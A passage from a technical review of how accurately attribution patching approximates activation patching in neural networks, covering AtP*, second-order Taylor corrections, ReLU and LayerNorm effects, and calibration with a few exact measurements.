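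### Early comparisons with measured effects

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) reports an early comparison for edges, the connections between pairs of components, in a small model that completes Python documentation strings. The R² between estimated and measured effects was only 0.27, and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531. Syed and colleagues concluded that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

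That doesn't follow from the slope. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, so the estimates and the measured effects must have had nearly the same spread, and the low slope mostly reflects scatter.

Some individual edges did have inflated estimates. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation of one such edge from its original value to its replacement, the output rose steeply at first and then flattened, so the starting slope predicted too large a rise. They found the same concave shape for the other outlying edges.

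Even so, on two of three tasks the top-ranked edges matched hand-found circuits better than did the edges chosen by ACDC, an automated search based on activation patching. A rough estimate can evidently be good enough to find a circuit, but agreement with hand-found circuits is only weak evidence that the estimates match measured effects.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for components with large measured effects and small estimates, which the usual routine of testing only the top-ranked components misses.

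One reason gradients can mispredict the effect of a patch is the softmax in attention, which turns a head's scores for earlier positions into weights that add up to 1. With two positions, the weight on one is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is its score minus the other's. At s = 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. If patching a key lowers s by 8, the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by 0.02, but it falls by 0.88, to 0.12. The gradient underestimates the drop because the softmax is saturated at s = 6, meaning that its curve is nearly flat there.

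Kramár and colleagues address this by recomputing the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, then multiplying the change in these weights by the output's slope with respect to them. In the example, the estimate would use the true fall of 0.88. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute in total than two extra forward passes. The method still approximates everything after the softmax linearly.

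The other cause is cancellation. When a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a modest error in estimating one of them can hide the total effect. Suppose a component raises the output directly by 1.0 and lowers it by 0.8 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by a quarter, the predicted total is 1.0 − 1.0 = 0.

To disrupt such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues use a method they call GradDrop. They repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute estimates with a small rescaling. In a 12-layer model, blocking the later layer in the example gives an estimate of 1.0, and the other passes give 0. The final score of 1/11, or about 0.09, is less than half the true effect, but the component no longer ranks at the bottom of the list.

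The two fixes together form the AtP* method. In Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion weights, most of the improvement on attention components came from recomputing the softmax. GradDrop raised the estimates for three neurons that attribution patching had badly underrated. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

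### Splitting the error

AtP* deals with particular causes of error. Zhang and Wang instead estimate the error itself, whatever its cause, by applying Taylor's theorem to the whole computation after the patched activation:

finite effect = attribution estimate + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian of M at the starting activation, and δᵀHδ is the curvature along δ times the squared length of δ. If the curvature changes at a rate of at most L₃ along the path, the remainder is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6. Doubling δ therefore multiplies the quadratic term by four and the bound on the remainder by eight.

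They use the quadratic term to judge whether an estimate can be trusted:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |attribution estimate|

A higher score means a less reliable estimate, despite the score's name. For the curve 2δ − δ² from the start of this report, the score is 1/2 at δ = 1 and 9/6 = 1.5 at δ = 3. A score above 1 means that curvature may reverse the sign of the effect, as it does at δ = 3.

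The quadratic term can also correct the estimate. H would be a huge table for a long activation, but the formula needs only the product Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product. Multiplying the gradient by δ and running a second backward pass through that calculation gives this product. In three models, the corrected estimate took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as plain attribution patching.

For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the path into K equal steps and recompute the slope and curvature at the start of each. The remainder from each step is at most 1/K³ of the original bound, so the total bound over K steps falls by a factor of K².

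The GeLU unit that moved from −4 to 1 earlier shows why it helps to recompute the curvature along the way. The slope at −4 predicts a change of −0.003, but the actual change is 0.84. Adding the quadratic term at −4 makes the prediction slightly worse, at −0.026. Recomputing the slope and quadratic term at −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0, and adding up the predicted changes for the five steps, gives 0.77.

### Results in models of up to 9 billion parameters

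Zhang and Wang tested attention heads in five model families on an indirect-object task, a greater-than task and factual recall. In the indirect-object task, a model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should answer "Mary". In the greater-than task, it completes a range of years with a later year. The table gives the average absolute error on the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects.

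| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 samples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
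| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | not run |

The version of integrated gradients in the last column changes one head at a time, so its path matches the intervention, unlike the path in the fruit-fly study. This requires a separate set of runs for each head. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten samples per head would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days for one task.

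On Pythia-410M, a single correction step more than doubled the error. The activations moved so far that the curvature at the start poorly predicted the curvature along the rest of the path, so the quadratic term overshot. Using at least three steps fixed this. The reliability score can't be used to detect the problem, because it is computed from the same starting curvature. A researcher who flagged the heads with high scores and corrected them with one step would have made some of the most important estimates worse.

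Integrated gradients averages the slope along the head's path, so its error should approach zero as the number of samples grows. On factual recall in Pythia-410M, however, the error is 64% with ten samples. Coarse sampling doesn't seem to be the cause, because on the same model's indirect-object task the error was 17.26% with ten samples and 18.47% with 35. The estimates and the measurements may differ in some other way, such as exactly which change each one covers. Until that is settled, the error that remains on these tasks is weak evidence about curvature.

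The fast version of the correction may add its own mismatch. Zhang and Wang describe computing one product for all heads together and taking each head's part from it. That part also includes the head's interactions with every other head, but activation patching changes only one head at a time.

Most heads are easier to predict than the top five. On factual prompts, the median error across heads was 4.1% in Pythia-410M and 7.4% in Gemma-2-2B, and one correction step cut these errors to 1.1% and 0.8%.

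In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons of Pythia-410M, 40% of the components scored above 0.3. These included 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the high-scoring components had errors that large. These figures imply that about 16% of all components had such errors, but only 3% of those with lower scores. The score is therefore mainly useful for choosing which components to measure, since the estimates for low-scoring ones can usually be trusted.

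### Local curvature and the response of later layers

The patched unit's own curvature predicts the error poorly. For a neuron with pre-activation z, this is the curvature of its GeLU, act″(z). It barely correlates with the curvature of the whole computation, which Zhang and Wang found to be 2 to 66 times as large. Correcting estimates with the local curvature alone gave errors above 750%, far larger than with no correction.

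The rule used earlier to split the curvature of an output measure explains why:

curvature of M in z = (slope of M in act) × act″(z) + (curvature of M in act) × act′(z)²

Both terms depend on the later layers. The same bend in a GeLU can have a large effect on M if the later layers respond strongly to the neuron's output and no effect if they don't respond to it. The effect can be positive or negative.

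Zhang and Wang argue that the error comes mainly from later layers rather than from the patched unit. This holds for attention heads, whose patched outputs enter the rest of the network linearly, but their own figures suggest that most of a typical neuron's error comes from its own GeLU. Replacing a neuron's value before the GeLU has the same measured effect as replacing the corresponding value after it, but the estimate's median error was 35.2% before the GeLU and 4.3% after it in Pythia-410M, and 35.4% and 6.2% in Pythia-2.8B. The estimate after the GeLU uses the exact change in the neuron's output, so its only error comes from later layers. Most of the error before the GeLU must therefore come from the GeLU itself, although later layers determine how much it matters.

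Researchers can remove this part of the error with almost no extra computation by patching neurons after the activation function, which is why Kramár and colleagues patch there. Recomputing a softmax exactly and linearising only what follows applies the same idea.

Zhang and Wang also compared their correction with AtP* on Pythia-410M. AtP* lowered the error on attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, and one correction step lowered it to 1.0%. However, they had to rebuild AtP* from its description, and they describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, while the original blocks gradients one layer at a time. The comparison may therefore understate how well AtP* performs.

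### Attention head L4H11

The attention head L4H11, in GPT-2's fifth layer, is an example of how an underestimate can cause problems. It detects repeated words. This helps on the indirect-object task because the name that appears twice is the wrong answer. Zhang and Wang measured the head's effect and estimated it on 50 prompts.

| | Score | Rank among 144 heads |
|---|---:|---:|
| Activation patching | 0.765 | 7 |
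| Attribution patching | 0.174 | 27 |
| One correction step | 0.404 | 12 |

The gradient underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. Testing only the 20 heads with the highest estimates would have missed the seventh most important head. Its reliability score was 0.230/0.174 = 1.32, so the method did flag it.

The correction recovered 0.230 of the missing 0.591. The other 0.361 comes from the remainder, which is larger here than the quadratic term that Zhang and Wang call dominant. The correction still moved the head into the top 20. The gain across the whole circuit was small because attribution patching had already found 19 of the top 20 heads.

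Zhang and Wang attribute the underestimate to a nonlinear interaction between the head's detection of repeated words and the swapped names. Saturated attention in later layers is one possible cause. The AtP* fix wouldn't correct for that saturation, because it recomputes only the softmax directly after a patched query or key.

### ReLU corners further along the path

The second-order correction assumes that M is smooth along the path. A ReLU breaks this assumption, and a second derivative at the start of the path contains no information about a corner further along it.

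For the earlier ReLU whose input moved from 3 to −1, the gradient predicted an output change of −4 instead of −3. The second derivative at 3 is zero, so the quadratic correction and the reliability score are also zero, and a score of zero would mark the estimate as perfectly reliable. All higher derivatives at 3 are zero too, so adding more terms wouldn't help.

Sampling the slope along the path works because some samples fall on the other side of the corner. When the pre-activation rises from −4 to 1, the output rises by 1. The multi-step method, which samples the start of each step, gives these estimates:

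| Steps | Estimated change | Error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

With five steps, the last sample lands on the corner, where software usually gives a slope of zero, so the method still misses the effect. Sampling the middle of each step would put the last sample at 0.5 and happen to give the right answer. In general, the error from one corner is at most the length of a step times the jump in slope. This error shrinks in proportion to 1/K, whereas Zhang and Wang prove a rate of 1/K² for smooth functions.

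The language models in the tests use smooth activation functions, so this failure doesn't directly affect those results. But a GeLU network with large pre-activations behaves much like a ReLU network, so a few samples can miss most of the bend near zero.

### LayerNorm, robot control and steering

Researchers had long suspected that LayerNorm caused much of the error. Nearly every language model applies this operation before each layer. It divides the activations by their standard deviation, so each component's effect depends on all the others. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm. In the smallest model, they replaced the activations entering each layer on 480 indirect-object prompts and compared the results with the gradient's estimates.

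Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate. The total error in a layer rose by an average of 0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 between layers. The control was a second model fine-tuned in the same way but with LayerNorm kept, so the extra training doesn't explain the result. The removal did reduce the error of direct logit attribution from 49% to zero. That simpler method treats LayerNorm's divisor as fixed, while attribution patching takes the divisor's slope into account, which may be why attribution patching didn't improve as well. Baroni and colleagues conclude that attribution patching's errors probably come from other nonlinear parts of the model.

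Accuracy can also vary greatly between models that do similar jobs. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They altered the instructions, for example changing "left" to "right", and patched the output of self-attention in the layers that generate movements. The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5.

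Changes of direction produced the clearest failures in π0.5. In several layers the gradient predicted effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were roughly −0.05 to −0.35. Leaving out these instructions raised the correlation only to 0.097, so they don't explain the whole problem. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest a threshold or saturation effect. They also ran each model at its released numerical precision, so rounding in the gradients could have contributed. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in results to one design feature, but a check on one model can't replace a check on another.

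For sparse-autoencoder features, the accuracy of local predictions depends heavily on the size of the change. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* steered four language models by adding a feature's direction to their activations. For steps of a quarter of the feature's standard deviation, the median ratio of measured to predicted response was between 1.000 and 1.001 in every model. For steps equal to the feature's highest observed activation, the predicted sign was still right for nearly all pairs of feature and task. At five times that activation, the measured response differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size for most pairs.

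This test is lenient because it measures half the difference between the effects of steering forwards and backwards, scaled by the step size, which cancels the quadratic term. For example, if a step of δ changes the output by 2δ − δ², a forward step of 1 changes it by 1 and a backward step of 1 changes it by −3. Half the difference is 2, which matches the gradient's prediction even though the forward step has only half the predicted effect. The failures at five times the reference size must therefore come from higher-order terms, and steering in one direction could fail at smaller steps.

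Swapping features between real prompts limits the changes to sizes the model normally produces. When Zhang and Wang did this with about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2, uncorrected estimates had a correlation above 0.999 with the measured effects.

### Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

Researchers can measure some effects exactly and use the errors they find to correct the other estimates, instead of calculating curvature. This works even if the path isn't smooth, because each measurement includes every corner and bend the intervention crosses.

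Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors in many components' estimates have the same sign on a single prompt. Their method, Guided-AP, measures a sample of components with high, medium and low estimates and adds the median error to every unmeasured estimate. If five sampled estimates are too low by 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.40, it raises the unmeasured estimates by 0.03, so the one extreme error doesn't distort the correction. The method uses its remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

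With 256 exact measurements per layer, a shared correction lowered the average error on the neurons of Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, depending on the task. The baseline used the same computing time to measure only the components with the largest estimates, so the gain comes from the correction.

In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and their errors on one set of prompts predicted their errors on another. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured each component's average error on some factual prompts and used it to correct the component's estimated average effect on new ones. This reduced the error in these estimates by 75% to 79% without any measurements on the new prompts. Using the average effects measured on the first prompts as the estimates gave errors 6 to 15 times as large, presumably because effects vary more between prompts than errors do. Because of the initial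 measurements, the method saves computation only after a few thousand prompts.

Multiplying all of a gradient's estimates by the same factor can sometimes remove most of their error. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) changed several activations at once in a small transformer trained on synthetic sequences. At the larger of two intervention sizes, saturation made the gradient overestimate the effects, and its predictions had an R² of 0.818. Rescaling the estimates by one fitted number raised this to 0.960 on interventions not used in the fit. Fitting that number to eight measurements was enough to reach 0.948.

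A multiplier, however, does not change the ranking of components by size, and it leaves an estimate of zero at zero. The Guided-AP shift can raise a zero estimate, but on a single prompt it raises every other unchecked estimate by the same amount. Neither correction can identify a particular component whose large effect the gradient does not reflect.

To check for these, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of components with low estimates. For each component, they compare the average effect of patching groups that include it with that of patching groups that don't. They then use a statistical test to put an upper limit on the size of any effect the ranking could have missed. This takes far fewer runs than testing every component. However, it assumes that the effects within a group roughly add up, so strong interactions between components can make the limit wrong.
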